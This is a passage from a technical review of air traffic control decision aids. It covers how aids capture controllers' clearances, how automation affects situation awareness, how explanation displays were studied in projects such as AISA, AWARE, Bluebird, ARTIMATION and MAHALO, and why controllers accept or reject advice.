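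In the earlier worked example, aircraft A is flying east and B north at the same level, both at 480 knots, and they will pass 2.8 miles apart in just under five minutes. The controller tells A by radio to turn 10 degrees right to pass behind B, then answers another call and never enters the new heading. A third aircraft, C, is 96 miles east and 10 miles south of A, flying west at the same level and speed.

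| Pair | Closest distance the aid predicts | Actual closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.8 miles, a conflict | 7.5 miles, clear |
| A and C | 10 miles, clear | 1.6 miles, a conflict |

Because the controller didn't enter the heading, the aid keeps warning of a conflict that the controller has already solved and gives no warning of the one that the turn created. If the controller had entered it, the aid could have flagged A and C nearly six minutes before they lost separation. Instead, the first warning may come from the short-term conflict alert, at most two minutes ahead.

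Software could detect that A is leaving its planned route, since A is 2.8 miles south of the route after two minutes. But A would also drift off its route if the crew had made a mistake, which the controller would need to correct. A program that compares flights with the clearances on their labels would flag A's crew for not following their clearance, although they did what the controller told them.

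An aid can get the controller's decisions from several sources, and each would have handled this turn differently.

| Source | What the aid would receive | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entry on the flight's label | Heading 100 | The controller forgets to type it or mistypes it |
| Data link | The clearance as sent | The controller gives it by voice instead |
| Trajectory sent by the aircraft | The route in the flight computer | The computer may still hold the old route while the crew fly a heading |
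| Speech recognition | The callsign, the turn and the number | The software mishears one of them |
| Gaze tracking | The fact that the controller looked at A and B | Many different decisions could follow the same look |

Trajectories sent by aircraft are most useful for climbs and descents, where the controller's clearance leaves much of the timing to the crew. According to ATC Network's *MUAC starts operational use of ATN Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Contract (ADS-C)*, controllers at Maastricht can see where an aircraft is predicted to finish its climb or start its descent. The data can also show that an aircraft will start a large turn early, which matters if the turn could take it into an active military area. The service covers only aircraft with the right equipment whose operators have registered. When the service began, the centre said it might later feed the data into medium-term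 conflict detection.

Speech recognition could fill in the missing heading without any typing. The software transcribes the radio call, extracts the callsign, the type of instruction and the value, and checks them against the traffic. If the transcribed callsign isn't in the sector but is one digit away from one that is, the software can substitute the real one. It can also use the pilot's readback to catch errors.

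Word accuracy is a poor guide to how well speech recognition would work here. If the software gets one word in 50 wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of ten-word clearances will contain at least one error. A wrong digit in a heading can be dangerous, while a missed "good morning" is harmless, so a trial should report how often the software gets the callsign, instruction and value all correct.

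For a controller who gives 60 clearances an hour, even 95% accuracy by that stricter standard would mean three missing or wrong entries an hour. With the 71% accuracy of Xue and colleagues' translation agent, there would be about 17. A wrong entry is worse than a missing one, because the aid then tests a route nobody has assigned. If the controller has to check all 60 entries to find even three errors, much of the time saved on typing is lost. A fair measure of workload would therefore include checking and correcting entries.

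Combining speech with gaze might help researchers measure awareness as well as fill in labels. A recording of both could show, for example, whether a controller looked at C before turning A. The programme for Session 5 of an aviation safety event in July 2026 lists a talk on this by Frederick De Cock of the Maastricht centre.

### When the controller only monitors

The controller also has to keep track of the aid, mostly by watching. A display can show which flights the aid is handling and what it plans for them, but the controller still has to read and understand that information. Researchers disagree about how much harder monitoring the aid becomes when the controller has little else to do.

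Willems and Truitt review evidence for and against keeping controllers actively involved. In 1988, Hopkin argued that controllers need to interact with the traffic to remember and understand it, and laboratory studies had found that people remember things they do themselves better than things done for them. But several studies that removed controllers' paper flight strips suggested that controllers can think as well or better when they have less to do, because their workload is lower.

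Willems and Truitt tested the question more directly with 16 working controllers from 12 US en-route centres. After four practice runs in a fictional high-altitude sector, each controller worked four half-hour scenarios, handling the traffic as usual in two of them. In the other two, they watched traffic that an expert had controlled in advance, with handoffs and label changes happening automatically. A new aircraft arrived about every two minutes in light traffic and every minute in heavy traffic. Every scenario included six SPAM questions, and afterwards the controllers matched aircraft labels to positions from memory.

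| Measure | Monitoring compared with active control |
|---|---|
| Time to answer questions about the present | About twice as long in heavy traffic, no clear difference in light traffic |
| Time to answer questions about the future | No clear difference |
| Labels matched correctly from memory | Fewer |
| Workload rating | Lower |
| Controllers' rating of their own overall awareness | No significant difference |

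The last row is the most worrying, because controllers who don't notice that their picture has got worse have no reason to look harder or ask for help. The Maastricht controllers who shared a sector with a machine at least realised that they were paying less attention to its flights.

The experiment is less conclusive about whether monitoring is dangerous. The participants could not change the traffic, so they had little reason to plan, and they had no failure to catch. The tests of answer times also appear to treat each controller's three answers as coming from three different people, which overstates the certainty. But half an hour may be too short to show the full effect. Willems and Truitt note that in most earlier studies of monitoring, attention declined only after long periods, such as two hours.

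An aid can also take over part of the work, and then the effect on awareness may depend on the part. David Kaber's group tested this with a more elaborate game than the one described in the previous section. Perry and colleagues had eight participants guide aircraft to two airports while watching a gauge, and the automation switched on when they did badly on the gauge. Each participant completed two trials without automation and two with each of four kinds:

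- acquiring information: a line swept around the radar display and briefly showed the route, speed and destination of each aircraft it passed
- analysing information: a table listed similar details for every aircraft, along with any conflicts
- deciding: the aid also recommended how to resolve the conflicts
- acting: a simulated control tower took over aircraft within 20 miles of the centre

The experimenter froze each trial three times to ask nine questions about each of the most relevant aircraft. Participants scored higher on perception, Endsley's first level of situation awareness, when the sweeping line was available than with manual control or any of the three other kinds of automation. The overall effect of the kind of automation on perception was significant (p = 0.005). For total awareness, the sweeping line was significantly better only than the simulated tower. Comprehension was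 slightly better during manual periods than automated ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.062).

The table gave participants much of the same information as the line, but they remembered less of it, probably because the line showed the details next to the aircraft, while participants had to look away from the traffic to read the table. If so, where an aid displays its information may matter as much as which stage of the work it automates.

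The type of help also affected how well participants worked after it ended. They landed more aircraft in manual periods after help with acquiring or analysing information than after help with deciding or acting. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants who had been following recommendations needed time to readjust to finding conflicts themselves. Sethumadhavan found a similar problem with 72 people trained on a simple simulator. According to General Aviation News (2009), those with more automation were worse at detecting collisions when it failed.

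Neither finding justifies a general rule about which stage to automate. The Kaber group's statistics come from 240 freezes but only eight people. In an earlier study with a different task, Kaber and Endsley found better awareness when the machine helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. According to *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, the group also hoped to use its awareness measure to decide when automation should switch on. In its present form, the measure can't do that with live traffic, because it requires freezing the traffic to ask questions.

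### AISA and AWARE

The European project AISA (2020–2022) tried to give an aid an explicit description of the traffic that it could compare with the controller's actions. According to SESAR JU, a knowledge graph stores linked facts, such as a flight's present level, its exit level and the point where it leaves the sector. A reasoning engine applies rules to these facts, and machine-learning modules add predictions of trajectories and conflicts.

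The rules are mostly simple. For example, an aircraft flying at 480 knots, 40 miles from its exit point and 4,000 feet below its exit level, has five minutes to climb and must do so at 800 feet a minute. If it is climbing at only 600, the system reports that it will not reach its exit level in time. The team automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks it listed. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the system needed about five seconds to process one picture of the traffic, which is close to the time between updates on a controller's display.

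For the main comparison, 20 licensed controllers worked simulated traffic at skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company. The people playing pilots sometimes deliberately ignored a speed or level clearance. Samardžić and colleagues picked 20 of the 80 main exercises at random and counted lapses by the controllers and by the system, which processed the recorded traffic.

| Check | Cases | Controllers' lapses | System's lapses |
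|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft not following its clearance | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Aircraft transferred on time and at the right level | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| New flight accepted on its label | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Aircraft and restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Aircraft in conflict | 78 | 16 | 10 |

The machine scored better, but the comparison was not equal. In the last row, a controller's lapse means that the short-term conflict alert went off, which can happen even when the controller has seen the conflict and is about to act. A lapse by the system means that it wrongly predicted enough separation. The controllers also worked on an unfamiliar simulator, without a planner to help them and without some of their usual safety nets. In the label check, the system scored 533 out of 533, but it was not connected to the labels, and a person had to check whether the controller had accepted each flight.

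Conflicts matter most, but accounts differ on how well the system detected them. AISA's coordinator told SESAR JU that the models predicted every serious conflict when they had enough training data. Häusler Hermann and colleagues, reporting on the same project, found an accuracy of 70% and called some predictions inconsistent. Both the controllers and the system missed some real conflicts and reported some that did not exist.

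The system could still be useful if it missed different conflicts from the controllers. If their misses were independent, about 2 of the 78 conflicts would go undetected by both, but if all ten of the system's misses were among the controllers' 16, that number would be ten. Samardžić and colleagues conclude that the system can identify all the controllers' lapses, but their conflict totals don't show how many conflicts both missed.

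There is stronger evidence that the system is better at routine checking. Häusler Hermann and colleagues also found it better than controllers at monitoring things that are unexpected or not obvious, such as a crew that doesn't follow a clearance. Software can compare every flight with its clearance each time the traffic picture updates, while a controller has to choose where to look.

The project also gave controllers the system's findings as spoken messages while they worked. The controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster, but the messages competed with pilots' radio calls and increased workload. Controllers also needed to deal with urgent matters first, so warnings about distant problems were often unwelcome. CORDIS reports that controllers judged their own awareness more critically when they knew about the machine's. That could correct the overconfidence seen in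 the FAA experiment, but it could also make controllers doubt an accurate picture of the traffic.

AISA had a description of the traffic but very little information about the controller. Its successor, AWARE, tries to add the controller's intentions. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists the project as running from June 2024 to November 2026. University of Linz's *AWARE* explains that the assistant compares the controller's attention and inputs with a list of tasks that need doing. Suppose flights A and B are in conflict and flight D is due for transfer to the next sector. If the controller keeps looking from A to B and opens A's heading menu, the software can infer that the controller is working on the conflict. It can then offer help with the conflict or transfer D by itself.

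This could prevent the kind of interference that annoyed participants in the Delft experiment, where the system had no record of their plans. But gaze is probably better evidence of what a controller has missed than of what the controller intends. A controller who hasn't looked at an aircraft for five minutes is unlikely to have noticed that it has left its level, whereas one who looks at aircraft A and B may be planning a turn or may have just decided that neither needs any action. The project's other aim, detecting lost awareness, therefore looks easier.

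Pérez-Castán and colleagues describe two ways for the assistant to handle a conflict. In advisory mode, it proposes a solution and the controller does the rest. In execution mode, it proposes a solution, waits for a set time (30 seconds in the experiments) and then carries it out. They say the controller must be aware of the proposal and accept or reject it, which suggests level 5 on the ten-step scale. But they also say the assistant acts autonomously once it has informed the controller and the set time has passed, which sounds more like level 6. At that level, an aircraft could turn before the controller had read the proposal.

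AWARE has published few results so far. According to the University of Zagreb, the team used eye trackers and body sensors to record controllers handling simulated Swedish traffic in Zagreb, in order to train the software. The partners presented the attention-tracking tools and their simulator trials to more than 50 people at an open day in Iceland in June 2026, but the university's announcement gives no figures from the trials. As the project stood in May 2025, the assistant would still have missed the spoken turn in the example above. CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness* lists voice communication as a possible later addition.

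## Showing the machine's advice and reasons

When a new proposal appears, the controller needs to see at a glance what the aid proposes, for which aircraft, by when, who will act, and what will happen if nobody does. Designers can easily forget to show who will act, because it may depend on a setting. In AWARE's execution mode, for example, the controller has 30 seconds before the aid goes ahead, even if they think it is waiting for approval.

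Aircraft A, B and C from the previous section are all flying at 480 knots, and the controller has not yet given any instruction. A is flying east and B north at the same level. C is flying west towards A on a track 10 miles south of A's. The aid proposes turning A right to heading 110.

| What the controller needs to know | Answer |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Turn right to heading 110 |
| Aircraft | A |
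| Deadline | About 39 seconds from now; a later turn would bring A within 5 miles of C |
| Who acts | The controller, by radio |
| Result of doing nothing | A and B lose separation in just under four and a half minutes |

The deadline is short because of C, even though the conflict is with B. If the display counted down only to the loss of separation, the controller would think they had more than four minutes to decide.

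### One conflict on three displays

The simplest display shows only the clearance, "A, right heading 110". The controller can read it in a second but may reject it. Heading 100 would already take A behind B with 7.5 miles between them, so 110 looks wasteful. The aid advised the larger turn because heading 100 would also take A within 1.6 miles of C, but the display leaves out that reason.

A second display, the solution space diagram from Delft, shows every heading and speed that would work. It draws A's velocity as an arrow whose direction is the heading and whose length is the speed. It shades the velocities that would lead to a conflict, and each nearby aircraft adds a roughly triangular zone. At 480 knots, B's zone covers headings from 073 to just under 095, and C's covers those from 096 to 108, so the controller can see that heading 100 would conflict with C. The controller can also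 see alternatives to the aid's answer. A could turn left to 070 and pass 6.5 miles from B, or stay on course, slow to 440 knots and pass 5.2 miles from B. The controller still has to choose, though, and the diagram doesn't show when A should turn back to its route.

A third display draws the aid's full plan for every aircraft. A's line bends right, passes B after four minutes and C after six, then turns back towards the sector exit. The controller can check the return turn and see whether the plan also moves B or C. But with 20 aircraft the display shows 20 plans, and A's line does not show why the heading is 110 and not 100, so the controller has to work out that C is the reason.

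### Ecological interface design

The solution space diagram comes from ecological interface design, an approach that Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed around 1990 for people who run industrial plants. The designer starts with the work the operator has to do. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen, in *Designing for Situation Awareness*, point out that most research examines what an operator is aware of, and few studies examine what the operator should be aware of. For a controller, that includes where each flight has to go, how the separation minimum limits its path, what speeds it can fly and where the other aircraft are. The designer then draws these limits to show the controller how they are connected. In the example, the controller can follow C's zone back to C, or look along its edge for a heading that avoids it.

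A display of this kind shows the alternatives without recommending one, which is useful when a recommended option can't be used. If A's pilot refuses heading 110 because of a storm, the controller can already see other options on the diagram. A controller given only the clearance would have to start again or wait for another proposal.

Zou and colleagues compare three versions of the idea. The solution space diagram shades unsafe headings and speeds. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver, which dates from the 1990s, marks the conflict zones along an aircraft's track on the map. The Travel Space Representation shades the places where a new turning point would be unsafe and limits the choice to routes with an acceptable delay. Each of its routes leads back to the original path, so it covers the return turn, which the solution space diagram leaves out.

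The Maastricht display, LORD, uses the same principle as the solution space diagram. Controllers there handle up to 5,500 flights a day. TU Delft (2024) says they can adjust the display to their own preferences and that the display lets them decide faster and more intuitively, but its announcement includes no measurements.

Zou and colleagues cite experiments in which solution-space displays supported controllers well, but add that the displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often do not lead to the best solution. This is unsurprising because the controller chooses the solution and may prefer a familiar one to the shortest one.

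A more serious problem is that the edges of the zones look exact. In the example, heading 095 fits into a gap of just over one degree between B's zone and C's. It is the smallest turn that works but, as with the earlier 5-degree turn, A would come too close to B if B flew 10% slower than predicted. A diagram that marks headings only as safe or unsafe makes 095 look as good as 110. In *Ecological interface design*, Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014) raised the similar concern that such a display could make the whole system less able to cope with normal variation. They developed a measure of how well a planned path withstands disturbances, calculated it for pairs of crossing aircraft, and suggested showing it to controllers.

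Bad data can also create a gap where none exists. If B transmits a position several miles behind its true one, B's zone appears in the wrong place on the diagram. The controller is more likely to notice the error if pointing at a zone highlights the aircraft that causes it, because the controller can then see that the zone doesn't match the aircraft's radar position.

### What the aid will do, and why

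Researchers often use "transparency" both for showing what an aid is doing and for explaining why. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for what a system is doing and how it works, and uses "explainability" for why the system did one thing and not another. An aid can have either without the other. It might show every detail of a neural network that no controller could follow, or warn that two flight paths are converging without showing how it found them.

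Zou and colleagues describe their route planner as interpretable in the technical sense, because an engineer can trace each step of its search. They add that only a test with controllers could show whether controllers understand it.

Explanations can also answer different questions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns Project Bluebird's simulator, gives an example of a counterfactual explanation: the agent turned one aircraft right because that aircraft would otherwise have lost separation with another, and it would have done nothing if the other had been 10 flight levels higher. In the example with A, B and C, an explanation like this would answer "why turn at all?" The controller who prefers heading 100 wants to know "why not 100?", and the answer is C. Fennedy and colleagues cite Tim Miller's argument that people usually want this kind of contrast.

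The controller can use the aid to answer that question without separate explanation software. If the controller enters heading 100 as a trial plan and the display marks a conflict with C, that conflict is the reason. But the controller has to think to test that heading, and has only 39 seconds.

An explanation also has to match the calculation behind the advice. Bluebird's displays circle the "relevant aircraft", those that influenced the agent's decision. Under the framework, developers must check separately for each agent what counts as relevant. If an aid chose heading 110 because of aircraft C but the display circled only aircraft B, the controller would get a believable but wrong explanation.

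Mallard, Bluebird's third agent, has one display for what it will do and others for why. Kent and colleagues keep the operational display deliberately minimal. It contains:

- the proposed path of every aircraft, marked with the points where Mallard expects to issue clearances
- clearances ready for the controller to review and issue
- conflict alerts with suggested solutions

The marked points can move because Mallard ties its clearances to events rather than clock times, which makes it harder to give the controller a fixed deadline.

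The detailed views are mainly for training and for reviewing scenarios. One lists the steps in a single aircraft's plan, with the conditions that start and end each step. Another replays how Mallard classified a conflict, chose a remedy from its ranked list and changed the plan. In one example, two aircraft will be too close together when one descends through the other's level in about 13 minutes. A controller can drag along a timeline to watch this happen and confirm that the problem is real.

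During normal work, these views stay hidden unless the controller asks for them. Kent and colleagues argue that controllers can check whether a plan is safe without checking how Mallard arrived at it, and that so much detail would burden them needlessly. The argument is reasonable, but they had not tested it. Although they had built prototypes of both kinds of display, the controllers in their walkthroughs reviewed Mallard's logic and did not test the displays. They had yet to settle how much information to show and what should happen when a controller overrides the advice.

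### Three levels of explanation

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) compared three displays that gave different amounts of explanation. The study, part of the European project ARTIMATION, involved 11 experts and 10 students who were about to leave training for a control centre. (The abstract swaps these two numbers.) Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who worked in research or training.

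A genetic algorithm, an evolutionary method like Falcon's, solved each conflict in advance. The three displays presented its solution as follows:

- The "black box" showed only the solution, with the instructions in order along each aircraft's path and the smallest distance between aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts.
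- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller had to wait.

The heat map resembles a solution-space display, but it is built only from the paths that the algorithm tried, so a blank area may still be safe. The map also gives a rough deadline for each turn, because the controller can see where along the path green changes to red.

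For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then saw one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds. They drew the solution they wanted to use and answered questions. Everyone used all three displays, in an order that varied between participants. The table gives average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
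| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Same (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the aid proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Same (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The explanations were meant to improve people's sense of why the aid had proposed a solution, but they did not. They also made the solution harder to understand. Across all participants, the black box was significantly easier to understand than the storyboard (p = 0.030) and more acceptable than either of the other displays. The differences in trust were not significant. Nearly all the averages in the table are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from nine people rather than all 21, so small differences mean little.

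In the debriefings, all 11 experts preferred the black box. Six students agreed with them, three preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. The experts said the black box was simpler and let them decide faster. Students who liked the heat map said it let them find their own solution, and some participants pointed out that a controller could use it to allow for weather the algorithm had left out. Others objected that its colours covered important information on the radar display.

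Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly, and using them in training, debriefing and less urgent planning. The experts' opinion is clear, but the study does not show that they would control traffic better with the black box. Participants estimated work performance themselves, and everyone had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds. The paper does not report how often participants caught a bad solution, though catching bad solutions is probably the best reason to show an explanation. The experts were also used to displays like the black box, while the other two displays were new to them.

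The paper describes three levels of explanation. At the first, users understand how the aid works; at the second, they can predict what it will do; and at the third, they can correct its mistakes. The project aimed only at the first, and the paper does not test the other two.

### Watching Hawk and Falcon

A Bluebird study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), shows how controllers use a simpler kind of explanation. Controllers thought aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not give the number of controllers.

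When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the others that were relevant to it. For Hawk, these were the aircraft that risked losing separation with the selected one. For Falcon, they also included aircraft linked through a chain of interactions, because Falcon plans all of them together. If A interacts with B, and B with C, then C is relevant to A even if A and C never come close. Falcon also drew its planned paths for the whole group. Hawk plans only one clearance ahead, so it had none to show. Both displays listed recent clearances in the corner.

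The circles helped controllers find particular mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was gaining on it. The controllers noticed that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. Without the circle, they could have seen that Hawk was too cautious but would have had more trouble working out why.

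The controllers also found faults that the circles did not explain. Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when they thought it could have returned to its own route, which they called "over controlling". They were judging by the standards they would apply to a colleague, much as the instructors had when Carvell and colleagues put the agents through the trainee examination. One controller became steadily more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a safe and transparent agent if its technique falls short of their standards.

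Controllers found Hawk easier to read than Falcon. One appreciated that Falcon showed what it planned to do with all the flights, but said that "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon is the more complicated agent and its display also contained more information, so either difference could explain the result. Showing Falcon's circles without its planned paths would help to separate the two effects.

The framework suggests a more familiar way to present plans. Trainees at NATS record instructions and look for conflicts on paper flight strips. Bluebird's simulator can turn an agent's plan into an imitation of these strips, so an instructor could read it in the same form as a trainee's.

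### When controllers want reasons

Fennedy and colleagues argue that researchers have been designing explanations without first asking whether controllers need them. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who averaged almost eight years' experience. Each controller imagined a busy sector in which an aid proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. The interviewers then asked whether an explanation would be necessary for each of 11 goals a controller might have, such as checking that the proposal was safe.

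All eight wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the aid, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own plan, seven of the eight needed no explanation, and the other wanted one only on request.

When the same controllers ranked the goals by importance, safety came first, and reports and supervisors came last. The controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations of safety problems and apparent bias. With only eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), but they give no support to the idea, which the earlier answers might suggest, that explanations matter most for reports.

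Some of the controllers also wanted help with the writing more than they wanted the aid's reasons. Two liked the idea that "AI could write it in a way that protects me". An explanation written to protect someone is a poor guide for investigators, so the system should save the original reasons for its advice and what it displayed to the controller.

The finding about matching advice agrees with the ARTIMATION debriefings, where experts tended to compare the proposal with their own solution. A match left them with little more to find out, but it doesn't prove that the solution is safe. In the example, an aid that had missed C might propose heading 100, and a controller who had also missed C would welcome it. If the display circled only B, the controller might notice that the aid had left C out.

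When the aid's advice differed from their own choice, half of Fennedy's controllers wanted an explanation, while the others did not or were undecided. One said they needed no reason after rejecting the advice, but another thought an explanation could change the decision completely. In the ARTIMATION debriefings, participants said a proposal that differed from their own made them think twice, and students were more likely to doubt their own solution. The Bluebird controllers used the circles to find out why an agent had done something they would not have done, but they were only watching and had no traffic of their own to handle. In simulations by another European project, MAHALO, adding explanations had no clear overall effect.

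Much of the disagreement seems to be about how long an explanation takes to absorb. A controller can take in a circle around C almost immediately. ARTIMATION displayed each solution for 60 seconds, and if a controller spent that long on a storyboard, the turn to heading 110 would no longer work. Fennedy's controllers also asked for short explanations, such as a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic or shows a few keywords. When traffic was changing quickly in training, their instructors had likewise pointed at the radar and talked, leaving longer explanations for a pause or the debriefing.

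Controllers therefore have good reason not to want long explanations while handling traffic, but this doesn't rule out short ones. Fennedy's evidence on this point is weak because the interviews involved no working aid and no time pressure, and only three of the eight interviewees held ratings for en-route control. A better test would give controllers live simulated traffic and occasional bad advice, such as a proposal for heading 100 made because the aid has no data on C. Researchers could then count how many bad proposals controllers caught when shown the clearance alone, with circles, or with the full plan.

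### Design rules

Only two of the rules below are based on how controllers used a display, while most of the others are based on what controllers said they wanted.

| Rule | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the aircraft that led to the advice | Bluebird controllers used the circles to diagnose a mistake by Hawk | Observation, preliminary |
| Let controllers see which headings and speeds are safe, and by how much | Experiments cited by Zou and colleagues support showing the options; nobody has shown that displaying the margin helps | Experiment for the options, reasoning for the margin |
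| Put the clearance first, drawn on the aircraft's path | All 11 experts and 6 of 10 students in ARTIMATION preferred this | Opinion |
| Show longer reasons only on request | Interviews by Fennedy and colleagues, ARTIMATION debriefings and Mallard's untested design | Opinion |
| Limit the number of planned paths on the screen | A comment from the Bluebird sessions about Falcon | Opinion |
| Use detailed explanations in training and debriefing | Recommended by Hurter and colleagues and requested in the interviews | Opinion |
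| Show the deadline and what the aid will do when it passes | Needed wherever an aid can act without approval; none of these studies tested it | Reasoning |

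## Whether controllers accept the advice

Controllers often reject advice that would have kept the aircraft safely apart. The aid may suggest turning an aircraft they would have left alone, or its suggestion may appear after they have already decided what to do. Checking the suggestion can also take longer than working out their own solution.

Whether an advisory is worth checking depends on how often the controller accepts the advice. Suppose a controller needs 10 seconds to solve a conflict alone, and starts from scratch after rejecting an advisory. If the controller accepts 57% of advisories, the aid saves time only if checking one takes less than 5.7 seconds. At 75%, the limit is 7.5 seconds. A controller who has already chosen a solution gains nothing from checking the advisory unless doing so exposes a mistake.

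*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers on making the aid solve conflicts as its user would, one remedy for rejected advice. Researchers call the degree of match "strategic conformance", which covers both the solution and the reasoning the controller perceives behind it.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

The figures of 57% and 75% come from an experiment by Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst. Earlier projects had tried to build software that solved conflicts the way a person would, but they could not guarantee that its solutions would match a particular controller's. Hilburn's group avoided this problem by not using a solver. They described the experiment in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) and *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014). Westin's *Strategic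 Conformance* (2017) gives a full account.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them still in training. In the first week, each handled 16 two-minute scenarios at four times normal speed, using only heading and speed changes. The scenarios were four originals and three rotated versions of each, with new waypoint names, so every controller solved each conflict four times. In the fourth week, they returned to work with what they thought was an automated adviser. Half its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers had 15 seconds to respond, and said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

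| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | -0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but some of the effect may come from the quality of the advice. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict by turning aircraft B right and the other four by turning A left. When shown a colleague's contrasting solution, 12 controllers would see advice to turn A and four would see advice to turn B. If most controllers turned B because that was better, the colleague's advice was worse on average than their own solutions, as well as different. Westin acknowledges that each conflict favoured certain solutions.

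Busy traffic raised acceptance from 57.0% to 74.6%, almost as much as a matching solution did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that controllers like the advice or that they are not checking it fully.

The controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions. To look for a bias against machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from software. The five said they preferred the human adviser, but this made no clear difference to which advice they accepted.

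Controllers' inconsistency is a better explanation. Westin analysed the solutions controllers had found without advice. The controllers tended to repeat their broad plan, such as whether to pass in front or behind and whether to move one aircraft or both, but were much less consistent about the direction of a turn or its size in degrees. An exact replay of a controller's own solution could therefore differ from what that controller wanted three weeks later.

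The display also affects these preferences. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), nine trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram. They solved conflicts by changing speed more often with the version that showed safe speeds as well as headings. Their recorded solutions came from the simpler version, so they may no longer have preferred them. The trainees accepted 77.8% of advisories that matched their recorded solutions and 66.7% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

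### MAHALO

The European project MAHALO tried to replace the replays with machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 controllers took part and that two had faulty data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. (The project's guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (2023) by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

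Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that did the routine work and proposed a heading whenever it found a conflict. The advice came from one of three models:

- The personal model reflected the individual controller's earlier solutions.
- The group model was a neural network trained on the controllers' combined solutions.
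- The optimised model ignored their preferences and used reinforcement learning to avoid losses of separation with as little deviation as possible.

The display showed the proposed heading alone, the heading on a solution space diagram, or the diagram with text that included the aid's target separation. Each controller saw all nine combinations of model and display for two conflicts, in which the aircraft's paths crossed at 68 and 134 degrees. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and work with the other aircraft.

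| Site and crossing angle | Agreement with the advice | Other effects of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Highest for optimised | Controllers changed the planned separation by 0.5 miles on average with optimised advice, 1.6 with personal and 1.5 with group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | Workload rose from personal to optimised advice (p = 0.044), but no two models differed significantly |
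| Sweden, 68 degrees | Lower for group than for the other two | Controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Lower for optimised than for the other two | Controllers often altered the optimised advice and generally accepted the rest as given |

Personal advice did clearly better than optimised advice in only one of the four cases, and did worse in another. Workload differed in one case, and only weakly. Cocchioni and colleagues still conclude that controllers are more likely to accept a personalised system, a firmer conclusion than these results justify.

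Much of the confusion came from the models. The team had too little data to train a neural network for each controller, so it based each personal model on patterns in how that controller had solved the same conflict six times. Most controllers had varied their choice of aircraft, direction of turn or separation. For the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers even rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was. The optimised model also differed between the sites. In Italy it advised early and aimed for about 7 miles of separation, but in Sweden it advised later and aimed for more than 10.

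In the three cases where agreement differed overall, controllers agreed more with advice that they rated as closer to their own solution. This supports the idea of strategic conformance better than the comparison of models does. However, controllers rated both agreement and similarity just after responding to the advice, so the two ratings may largely reflect the same judgement.

### Preferred separation margins

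The amount of separation explained some of the differences between controllers. In the earlier example, without aircraft C, turning A right by 10 degrees gives 7.5 miles of separation from B and turning it by 15 degrees gives 9.8, and both are safe. A controller who usually leaves about 7 miles will see the larger turn as a waste, while one who prefers 10 will find the smaller turn uncomfortable. Either can change the other's solution into their own by adjusting the heading by 5 degrees.

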